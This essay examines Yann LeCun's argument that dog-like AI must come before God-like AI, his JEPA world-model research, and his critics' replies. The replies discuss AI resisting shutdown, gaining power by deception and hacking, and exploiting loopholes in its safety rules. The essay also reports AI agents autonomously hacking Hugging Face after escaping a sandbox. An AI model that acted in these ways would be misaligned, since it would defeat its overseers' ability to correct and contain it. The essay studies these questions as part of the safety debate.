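# Yann LeCun's claim that dog-like AI must come before God-like AI

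## What LeCun posted, when, and what he was answering

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, holds that nobody will build an AI far beyond human ability without first building one that understands the world about as well as a dog or a cat. He argued this in 2023 and 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, in response to people who were warning that such an AI could wipe out humanity. He concluded that it was too early to work on making superintelligent machines safe.

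The catchiest version of LeCun's argument is the pun that dog-like AI has to come before "God-like AI". It dates from 2023, perhaps April, but its exact wording and date are unconfirmed. A series of his other statements from December 2021 to October 2024 is a better guide to what he claimed, and most of them are clearer than the pun.

LeCun's posts carried weight because of his standing in the field. TIME's *Yann LeCun* recounts that in the 1980s many people mocked his idea that artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units) could imitate the brain. Those networks underlie nearly all modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who by mid-2023 were among the people he was arguing against.

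### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text), in March 2023. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam, and people disagreed about what that meant. LeCun was one of many who thought it meant less than it seemed to. Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that chatbots make so many errors because they analyse patterns without actual understanding.

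Later in March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They feared machine-made propaganda, mass automation of jobs, and a loss of human control over society. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

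In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, popularised the phrase "God-like AI" for what the most worried people feared, in an essay in the *Financial Times*. Researchers usually call this superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The phrase spread quickly, including among people who did not share Hogarth's alarm. By 31 May *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, had used it, in lower case, in a passage on whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems.

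LeCun at first doubted that his fellow laureates were seriously afraid. In an April 2023 Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he wrote that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. A commenter copied the discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong post *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* (2023).

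Within weeks, Hinton had left Google with a public warning. Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control is usually called existential risk from AI. LeCun set out to rebut the case made by AI-risk proponents, the people who think this risk is serious enough to act on now.

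It is unconfirmed whether LeCun answered the statement with a dog comparison the same day. He gave a fuller answer, which has a firm date, in Paris about two weeks later.

### The statements that can be dated

LeCun was already comparing AI with dogs almost a year before ChatGPT came out. On 19 December 2021, he posted a three-part thread on Twitter (now X) with the question "Why debate human-level AI when we can't approach dog-level intelligence yet?" The date comes from the post's ID number, in which Twitter encodes the time. Dividing that number by 2^22 and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. LeCun therefore didn't come up with the comparison to play down GPT-4, but the events of 2023 gave him a larger and more frightened audience for it.

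After GPT-4's release, LeCun made the same complaint using an aircraft analogy, writing on Twitter that many discussions of AI safety seemed "as speculative as discussions about airliner safety in 1890". He thought it was premature to argue about risks and safety mechanisms before somebody had a basic design and basic demonstrations of a system that could credibly reach human-level intelligence.

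LeCun was blunter in April 2023, in the Twitter arguments that Mowshowitz collected. The main one was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. LeCun wrote that without "a semi credible design", "we are discussing the sex of angels". He added that, at worst, engineers would find no good way to make such machines safe and so would not deploy them.

The Paris remarks of June 2023 are the fullest. LeCun spoke at VivaTech, a technology conference, and Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) gives several of his sentences at length, taken from a report by the broadcaster CNBC. His complaint was that large language models learn from text alone, while most of what people know has nothing to do with language. He offered a contrast. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but no AI system can load a dishwasher, which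 a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". From this he inferred that the field was "missing something really big", and that it would need the missing thing to reach even a dog's intelligence, let alone a human's. (What he thinks is missing is, roughly, a world model: an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including as a result of one's own actions.)

LeCun also spoke to the press in Paris that week. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasted the fears of company bosses with his view that the extinction threat was "preposterously ridiculous". The technology site TechSpot reported that, on the same occasion, he compared the demand to make human-level AI safe with asking somebody in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make one safe. He also described an AI as powerful as a rat's brain as a step on the way to anything more powerful.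 He told the BBC that machines would definitely overtake people, but that this was years away, if not decades.

Eleven months later, in May 2024, LeCun made the comparison with a cat. A researcher who was leaving OpenAI had written that it was urgent to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that this would first take "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He returned to the theme that October in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he held that today's AI is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently suggested that artificial general intelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. LeCun thought it could easily take decades, and that the dominant approach would never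 achieve it. He has since left Meta to run his own company. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he was still telling audiences in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

### How the claim changed in retelling

Most people met these remarks second-hand, and the second-hand versions differ in ways that matter to the argument.

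Press coverage simplified the VivaTech talk most. In the sentences that Business Insider quotes directly, LeCun says that something is missing and that neither human-level nor dog-level intelligence will arrive without it. The headline turns this into a ranking, with chatbots below dogs and cats. That is a fair summary, since he plainly held that view, but a ranking is much easier to attack. Anyone who takes LeCun to mean that dogs beat chatbots at everything can object that a dog can't pass the bar exam, but LeCun had brought up the exam himself as half of his own contrast.

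ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist* also reports the ranking, and adds that models like ChatGPT lack emotions, creativity, sentience and consciousness. The remarks Business Insider quotes mention none of these four and concern knowledge of the physical world. The addition changes the subject, because a machine might meet LeCun's standard by understanding how objects move and planning accordingly, without feeling anything. Mezha.Media's *Language models are inferior to dogs in intelligence, says Meta's chief scientist* (2023) repeated ZDNET's list a few days later, with "sentience" changed to "sensuality", presumably in translation. Neowin's *Generative AI still not as intelligent as a dog* extended the claim to generative AI, which includes programs that make pictures and video, although LeCun's complaint in Paris was about systems that learn only from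 text. Meta was then trying to train AI on video, which he considered more promising.

Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* changes LeCun's house cat condition. It says he asks people to create a system that surpasses a house cat before they worry about superintelligence, but he had asked only for the beginning of a hint of a design. A few pages of plausible engineering would count as a hint of a design, while a working system would take a finished research programme. Someone who waited for the working system would start on safety a good deal later.

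The Global Advisors website has a tidy version of the claim, that "we will have to reach cat-level AI and dog-level AI" before human-level AI. Its origin is unconfirmed. It matches the sequence LeCun describes elsewhere, but it leaves out his view on safety, which he gave in response to the warnings of 2023.

### Order and timing

The pun runs two claims together, and they need different evidence.

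The claim about order is that animal-level understanding has to come before superintelligence. This is a prediction about technology, and it would be wrong if engineers built a system that far exceeded people in nearly every intellectual task but still lacked a dog's grasp of its surroundings. LeCun's remark about the rat's brain is a prediction of this kind, not a claim about what anyone should be working on.

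The claim about timing is that work on making superintelligence safe is premature until dog-level AI, or at least a design for it, exists. This is advice about what people should do now. LeCun's comparisons to the turbojet and the airliner are arguments for this claim. They rely on the idea that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing roughly what it is, and they don't depend on animals or on any sequence of stages.

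Someone can hold either claim without the other. A person might agree that dog-level AI must come first and still want safety research today, because the research will take a long time or because the gap between dog-level and God-like AI may turn out to be short. Another person might expect language models to lead to superintelligence without a dog-like stage, yet think that safety work can make progress only once there is a prototype to test. To get from the order to the timing, LeCun must also assume that the missing stages will take long enough to leave time for safety work later. He made that assumption in Paris when he said "years, if not decades", but this is a separate forecast that the pun does not support.

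LeCun had another reason for calm, separate from both claims. He told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines", and Neowin reports him as saying that being smart has no correlation with wanting to take over. If he is right, dog-level AI could arrive tomorrow without giving cause for alarm, but his claim that dog-like AI must come before God-like AI could be true even if he is wrong about this.

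LeCun has not been consistent about how much must exist before safety work stops being premature. In April 2023 he required only a semi-credible design. In his post about airliners he also required basic demonstrations. His turbojet comparison seems to require the invention itself, while in his house-cat post he asked only for a hint of a design for a cat-level system. The gap between the strictest and mildest of these standards could be many years of research. LeCun has also proposed his own design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), as a route to machines that understand the physical world. Anyone who finds it semi-credible could conclude, by his April 2023 standard, that the time to discuss safety has already come.

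## LeCun's case: why an understanding of the physical world must come first

LeCun argues that dog-like AI must come first because any highly capable machine will need to remember, predict and plan as animals do. A dog chasing a ball that has rolled behind a sofa remembers where the ball went, expects to find it by going round the end, and plans a series of movements to get there. LeCun thinks language models can't do this, and that training them on more text with more computing power won't change that.

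### From animals to world models

LeCun set out the argument at length in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He named four abilities he considers essential to intelligence in people and animals: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models have at best a very primitive form of each.

An animal or machine can use a world model to plan. The model predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action, so the animal or machine can compare the predicted results of different actions before acting and choose the one that leads to its goal. The model can leave out most of the detail, as long as it keeps what matters for the choice.

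A language model writes by picking a likely next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text and repeating the process. LeCun compares this to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking. By contrast, he thinks people use a mental model unrelated to language when they imagine turning a water bottle by 90 degrees.

Fridman asked whether a network might acquire a world model by learning to predict text well enough. LeCun replied that prediction is probably the right way to build one, but that predicting words most probably won't produce one, because language carries too little information. Much of his case depends on this answer, which is an empirical claim about language models and could be false even if everything he says about dogs is true.

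LeCun's evidence that AI is missing something comes mostly from everyday skills. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions, while robots come nowhere close. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which chess and calculus are easy for computers but picking things up is hard. The examples are good evidence that AI lacks something, but they don't show that the missing thing is a world model, or that a machine would need one to outdo people at, say, mathematics.

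LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one would do. In this respect, his position is milder than the pun suggests. The machine that comes before superintelligence has to learn from an environment much richer than text, but it doesn't need a body.

### The data comparison

LeCun's best-known argument that text carries too little information is a calculation of how much data a child sees. He has changed the input figures since 2024, and the new ones appear in his September 2025 slides for a talk at New York University and his April 2026 slides for a lecture at Brown.

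| | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 9 × 10^13 bytes |
| Flow through the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Total seen by age four | 1.1 × 10^15 bytes | 1.1 × 10^14 bytes |
| Child's total divided by text total | about 55 | about 1.2 |

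In 2024 LeCun rounded the ratio to 50. He added that a child has taken in more data than a language model after 300 waking hours, or about a month. With the newer figures, this takes 12,500 hours, or just over three years. Language models now train on more text, but most of the increase comes from LeCun's lower estimate for the optic nerve, which is now one byte per second per fibre instead of ten.

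LeCun still concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he made the comparison on stage in Paris in July 2026. His figures still support it, but only narrowly, and another modest increase in training text would reverse it. The comparison can therefore no longer show that language models are short of data.

The comparison can still support a different and arguably better argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that babies work out at around eight to ten months that unsupported objects fall. If a child's waking hours are spread evenly, a ten-month-old has taken in about 2.4 × 10^13 bytes on the new figures, roughly a quarter of what a language model is trained on. Babies therefore learn about gravity from less data than language models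 do, and without reading anything. If language models lack this understanding, the reason must be the kind of data they learn from or the way they learn, and more text of the same kind might not help.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that it counts bytes rather than information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes at the new rate and learns almost nothing. The LessWrong post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked the 2024 figures, found another estimate of the optic nerves' capacity near 2 MB per second, and added that the real information content was probably orders of magnitude lower. Text is also compressible, so a fair comparison would have to compress both, which LeCun's slides don't attempt.

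Fridman objected that language is already a compressed record of what people have learned about the world, so a byte of text might be worth far more than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and the mental models they use. This seems right about skills such as gripping a wet glass, which few people describe. It is less convincing about mechanics or chemistry, which people have written about in great detail. Counting bytes can't show how much about the world is missing from text.

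### Error accumulation

LeCun's other argument against language models concerns how they write. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that this probability is the same for every token whatever came before, and that a wrong answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded in the Harvard slides that models of this kind "are doomed" and that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

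The formula assumes that every token carries the same, independent risk of error and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Neither assumption describes language models well. Most tokens in an answer are nearly determined by the ones before them, so the risk is concentrated at the few points where more than one continuation is plausible. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 such points, each with a 1% risk of error, it will be right about 82% of the time. Models can also review and correct what they have written. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.01% per token, and a 1,000-token answer will be right about 90% of the time.

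LeCun has since conceded part of this. He told Manyika that some systems now have a language model produce many candidate answers while a second network rates them and picks the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models. He also acknowledged that computers can run and check programs and mathematical proofs, whereas most other answers need a human judge. Error accumulation is therefore a serious worry mainly where nothing can check the work, and it gives little reason to expect language models to fail at code or proofs. LeCun was arguing that the field needed a new kind of system, and developers got a long way by adding search to the old kind, although a defender could reply that adding search supports his case.

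### How JEPA works

LeCun described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), where he begins by asking how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. He proposes that they learn from video and other sensory data by making predictions, without trying to predict everything.

LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues tried for about ten years to make programs learn from video in the obvious way, by predicting the next frame pixel by pixel, and essentially failed. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the texture of the carpet about to appear. With text, a program can handle such uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in a fixed list, but no one knows how to do that usefully for every possible frame of video.

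A joint embedding predictive architecture avoids the problem by predicting a summary. One network, the encoder, turns what the system has seen so far into a list of numbers that describes it in abstract terms. A second encoder, usually a near-copy of the first, does the same for what comes next. A third network, the predictor, then tries to get from the first list to the second. Training reduces the error

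|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is the part the system has seen, y is the part it has to predict, E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. Because the system measures its error between summaries, it loses nothing by leaving the carpet out. LeCun's comparison is with the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule in it.

In this setup, the networks can predict perfectly without learning anything if both encoders produce the same output for every input. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the technical work on JEPA goes into preventing it. One common method sets the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first's, instead of letting training adjust them directly to make prediction easier.

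To act, the system also needs its predictor to take an action as input, and it needs a cost, which is a number that is low when the predicted outcome is good. It then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first one, looks at the result and plans again. For longer tasks, LeCun wants the system to plan at several levels. His example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the top level, the system plans to reach the airport. At the next level, it plans to find a taxi, and at the lowest, it works out how to get down to the street.

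### What JEPA systems have done so far

Two sets of experiments from 2025, both with LeCun among the authors, test the main parts of the design. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from research on babies. They showed a video model called V-JEPA pairs of clips that matched except that one included an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They measured how far the model's predictions were from what came next, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip produced the larger error. Guessing would score 50%.

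V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of clips, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. A model that predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, did little better than untrained networks. The comparison with the language models is loose, because they had to say in words which clip was impossible and they date from 2024. Garrido and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show such models can't learn physics. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of footage, replayed many times, still scored above 70%, which is another sign that the sheer volume of data isn't what matters.

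V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape, but it was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. It processed clips of only three or four seconds and couldn't take actions into account. The researchers suggest that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, an opinion paper from later in 2025, also suggests in its title that watching may not be enough.

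In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) added actions. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They used the system to control arms in two laboratories absent from the training videos. Given a photograph of the goal for each task, the program sampled 800 possible movements, predicted the result of each, and scored each result by its distance from the goal photograph in the abstract space. It narrowed the search around the best candidates, repeated this ten times, and then moved the arm.

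The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each. Octo is a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
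| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This supports LeCun's approach, because a system that learned mostly by watching planned movements in rooms it had never seen and beat the imitator on every task that involved an object. But the system is still far less capable than a cat. In the timed tests it looked only one movement ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each one, so the 18 steps allowed for moving a cup would take nearly five minutes of computing. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks they also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so people did the higher-level planning that LeCun wants the machine to do.

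Assran and colleagues also report that the system's predictions get worse the further ahead they go, because each one builds on the last. LeCun criticizes language models for the same weakness. JEPA compensates by observing the world again after every movement, much as a language model can reread its own output.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) had the predictor work with separate objects in the scene. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's system. On tasks that involved placing an object, Slot-JEPA succeeded 76.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2.1 never did. *RoboJEPA* (2026) kept the V-JEPA encoder and trained a new predictor on a much larger collection of demonstrations from several kinds of robot, to study how performance grows with data and model size. These are large gains on narrow tasks, and none of these systems comes near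 an animal that can find its way around a house, remember yesterday and decide for itself what to do next.

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is pursuing this work. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" to mean the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans, which needn't be at human level, so the company is in effect named after the dog-like stage. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun would be executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded a health technology firm, chief executive. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion by March 2026. LeCun now has a financial stake in the argument as well as a reputational one, though he was making it years earlier. He is cautious about timing, and said in the lecture that Brown University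 reported that, at the very best, the field might be convinced within five years that it is on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Safety as part of the design

The airliner and turbojet comparisons rest on a view of how engineers make things safe. A jet engine is safe because of particular measures against particular failures, such as cracked blades and overheated bearings. Someone who set out in 1930 to make jet engines safe would have known about propellers and pistons, and could easily have spent years on the wrong problems. On this view engineers learn how a machine fails by building it, and they make it safer by improving the same design. (AI-risk proponents dispute the analogy.)

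In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain software during tests. He does see a risk in today's agents, though. At Brown, he said it might be dangerous to let a system act when it can't predict the consequences. On this view, world models would make AI safer as well as more capable, which gives him another reason to want them first.

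According to the podcast description *EP20* (2025), LeCun thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching dog-level intelligence, not human-level intelligence. If he is right, progress beyond dog level may be quick and leave little time for the safety work he wants to postpone.

LeCun proposes to make his design safe through what he calls objective-driven AI. The system would choose actions that minimise a total cost with two parts. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail objectives, which the system can't change, add a penalty whenever a plan passes through a harmful state. For example, a robot clearing a table might find that the quickest plan swings a knife past somebody's arm. The guardrail would raise that plan's cost enough that the robot would choose a slower one. In the Harvard slides, LeCun applies guardrails to every step of a plan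 and at every level of planning. He contrasts this with language models, whose developers try to train bad behaviour out of them afterwards.

Guardrails are attractive because safety would no longer depend on the system learning good habits from examples. But a guardrail can only penalise harm that the world model predicts and the cost function detects. V-JEPA was near chance on collisions, and V-JEPA 2's predictions got worse with distance. Somebody would also have to write a cost function that detects an injured or deceived person in an abstract list of numbers. The robot experiments don't test this part of the proposal, because the cost in V-JEPA 2 was only the distance to the goal photograph. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because the training data contained few larger movements.

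## The replies of those who think AI could be catastrophic

LeCun's opponents don't claim that chatbots understand the world as well as dogs do. Bengio agreed in 2024 that the dialogue systems of the time reasoned and planned worse than people, and some who warn of AI risk share LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. But they deny that any of this makes safety work premature. One reply, about the order, is that an AI could be dangerous without a dog's grasp of its surroundings. Three more are about the timing and would hold even if LeCun were right about the order. Other replies are directed against his wider view that engineers and institutions will keep AI under control, rather than against the quip.

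### Danger without dog-like abilities

Bengio wrote *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) after many debates with LeCun. He argues that what an AI can do matters, not how it does it. He defines human-level AI as a system as good as a human expert at practically any cognitive task, excluding tasks that need physical action. He says an AI would be dangerous even before that point if it matched the best human AI researchers, because a single company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break to develop better AI. Some of the copies could work on robotics, in which case something close to God-like AI would come first and then build dog-like AI.

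Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point about animals in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He was answering the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, but that this does little to help them. By the same reasoning, an AI that was worse than a dog at chasing a ball could still be dangerous to people.

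LeCun answers that any highly capable system needs memory, prediction and planning, and that dogs are just a familiar example. An AI without these abilities would make a poor researcher. This is plausible for long projects in which nobody can check the intermediate steps. But some of his other remarks fit badly with the idea of a ladder of intelligence. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* (2023), a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he said that human intelligence is "very specialized". And in a 2019 argument with Russell on Facebook, he pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant that people could defeat a superintelligence, but the example also shows that something can be deadly without understanding anything.

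Physical ability matters for one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI replaces humanity. An AI that can't run power stations or replace broken hardware needs people to do it, and would harm itself by killing them. Bengio sees a clear incentive for an AI to get rid of humanity once it can control robots that do this work. Until then, an AI could still gain power through persuasion, deception and hacking, all of which Bengio mentions, and could get people to do the physical work for it. LeCun's order may therefore hold for an AI that replaces humanity but not for one that escapes human control.

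### Preparing before there is a design

In his best-known reply on timing, Russell says that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. When to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the solution will take. If superintelligence is 30 years away and making it safe takes 20, the work can wait ten years. If both numbers are unknown, waiting risks starting too late. Bengio adds that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

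The asteroid analogy doesn't fully answer LeCun's objection, which is that nobody knows what a superintelligent machine will look like. He asked Ng how anyone could design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Astronomers, by contrast, know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path.

Russell gave a better answer in the Facebook argument. He said people can see that a very capable machine with the wrong fixed objective would be a problem without knowing how it will pursue that objective. He proposed that people stop building machines that way. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. He was already saying that, without "a hint of a beginning of a design", they were arguing about the sex of angels.

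Russell seems right that some safety work can come before a design. In 1930, a government could have set up an office to investigate air crashes without knowing anything about jets. LeCun has a stronger case about the technical details, which depend on the machine. Nobody in 1930, for example, could have designed a better turbine blade for a jet engine.

The two sides also differ over whether people could recover from a serious mistake. LeCun expects engineers to find problems in small trials and fix them, as they did with cars and aircraft. When he made this argument to TIME, the editors added a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. In their conversation, Ng raised the harder case of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on containment rules for some DNA experiments. Ng thinks they were right, because a pathogen might escape and no government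 could switch it off. He thinks AI is different because governments can make companies shut down their servers.

Ng accepts that precautions can be sensible before an accident if the accident would be irreversible. Russell argues that an accident with a superintelligent AI would be irreversible, because the AI would foresee the attempt to switch it off and take steps to prevent it. If he is right, trial and error would work for weaker systems but not for a superintelligent one.

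When OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, LeCun objected that nobody just "solves" safety, for turbojets or for AI, and that making them safe takes continuous refinement. This is a good criticism of the deadline, but it is also a reason to start early if there is already something to refine.

### How quickly AI could pass from animal to superhuman

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that people overestimate the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein because they usually compare people with one another. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost in the same place. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to apes, and only a few million more to get to humans. An AI that improved at a steady pace along this scale might spend decades below the level of an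 animal and then quickly pass the whole human range.

The argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for dogs, whose ancestors split from ours roughly 90 million years ago. Evolution may also be a poor guide to engineering. But LeCun accepts a similar point when he says that reaching dog-level AI is the hardest part.

Bengio argues that AI could advance quickly if AI systems do the research, because each improvement would provide better researchers for the next round. He thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could take months. He also cites Hinton's point that identical copies of a digital system can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which brains can't do.

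LeCun has called it "utterly impossible" for an AI to leap suddenly far beyond human ability, a scenario known as a "hard takeoff". He expects AI systems to improve gradually, with time to correct each one. A commenter on LessWrong partly sympathised with him but thought "utterly impossible" was too strong, and put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months above 10%.

Those who think AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether it will advance gradually or in a sudden leap. Scott Alexander recounts the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also argued for it in a 2018 essay. The gradual progress Christiano describes is still very fast. The world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one, whereas at recent growth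 rates doubling takes more than twenty. Someone can therefore agree with LeCun that there will be no sudden leap and still expect God-like AI to follow dog-like AI too soon to allow decades of patient engineering.

### Recognising when the time has come

LeCun's advice to wait assumes that people will know when to stop waiting. Yudkowsky disputed this in a 2017 essay, where he argued that there is no fire alarm for human-level AI. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only one person in ten reported it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly lets people leave without looking foolish, and he thinks no event in AI will do that.

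He added that even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. These cases weaken LeCun's comparison with airliners in 1890. But the first scheduled passenger flights came about a decade after the Wrights' first flight, so engineers had some time between the prototype and the product, which they might not have with AI.

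ChatGPT is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim. It alarmed Bengio but not LeCun, though the two had shared a Turing Award, so it didn't work as an alarm. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said he had read books about AI safety before ChatGPT without taking the arguments seriously. He changed his mind when he saw that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and thought about his children's future. LeCun looked at the same system and concluded that the field was missing something big. In a post on X, Hinton complained that LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of equally qualified experts.

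Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but he expects to see new security risks coming "long before they get here". In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that merely annoying machines will come long before malevolent ones. On this view, dog-like AI would serve as a warning of more dangerous AI.

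An early accident would help only if people acted on it. Mowshowitz says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026) that he is grateful the attack on Hugging Face exposed the problem in an easily preventable form, but that this also lets people blame it on incompetence. LeCun similarly blamed the sandboxes. He may have been right, but almost any early accident will have a local cause like this.

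### The exchange with Yudkowsky

When LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in April 2023, they mostly debated whether people could control a superintelligence and hardly mentioned dogs. LeCun held that society already controls superhuman entities, since corporations can do far more than any one person and corporate law restrains them. Yudkowsky answered that "humans really scale very poorly", noting that Garry Kasparov had beaten a huge team of chess players led by four grandmasters. He also doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann, so success in governing Meta would be little evidence that people could govern a superintelligence.

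One reader of the transcript objected that most economic work is unlike Kasparov's chess game, because more people can do more of it at once. Mowshowitz, who thought LeCun's argument was nonsense, repeated a reminder that the East India Company had raised armies and conquered a large share of the world's population, an example that makes corporate law look less reassuring.

Bengio has since given a more precise objection. Suppose an AI has a goal G and a written safety rule S. If it can easily achieve G without breaking S under any interpretation, there is no problem. If the two conflict, the AI has a reason to search for an interpretation of S that permits G, as corporate lawyers do with tax codes. Legislators can close the loopholes that lawyers find, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct the rules for a superintelligence. The same objection applies to the guardrails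 in LeCun's design, because people would have to write those too.

In these arguments, LeCun repeated his remark about the sex of angels and added that nobody would deploy machines they couldn't make safe. Mowshowitz took this to mean that LeCun saw no risk at all. The commenter who had questioned the "utterly impossible" takeoff disagreed, arguing that someone who expects people to see a threat and stop is not denying the threat. The commenter said this position implies support for measuring the danger and for institutions that can slow things down, and thought the real disagreement was about "how much warning we get in advance" and how reliably companies like Meta would stop.

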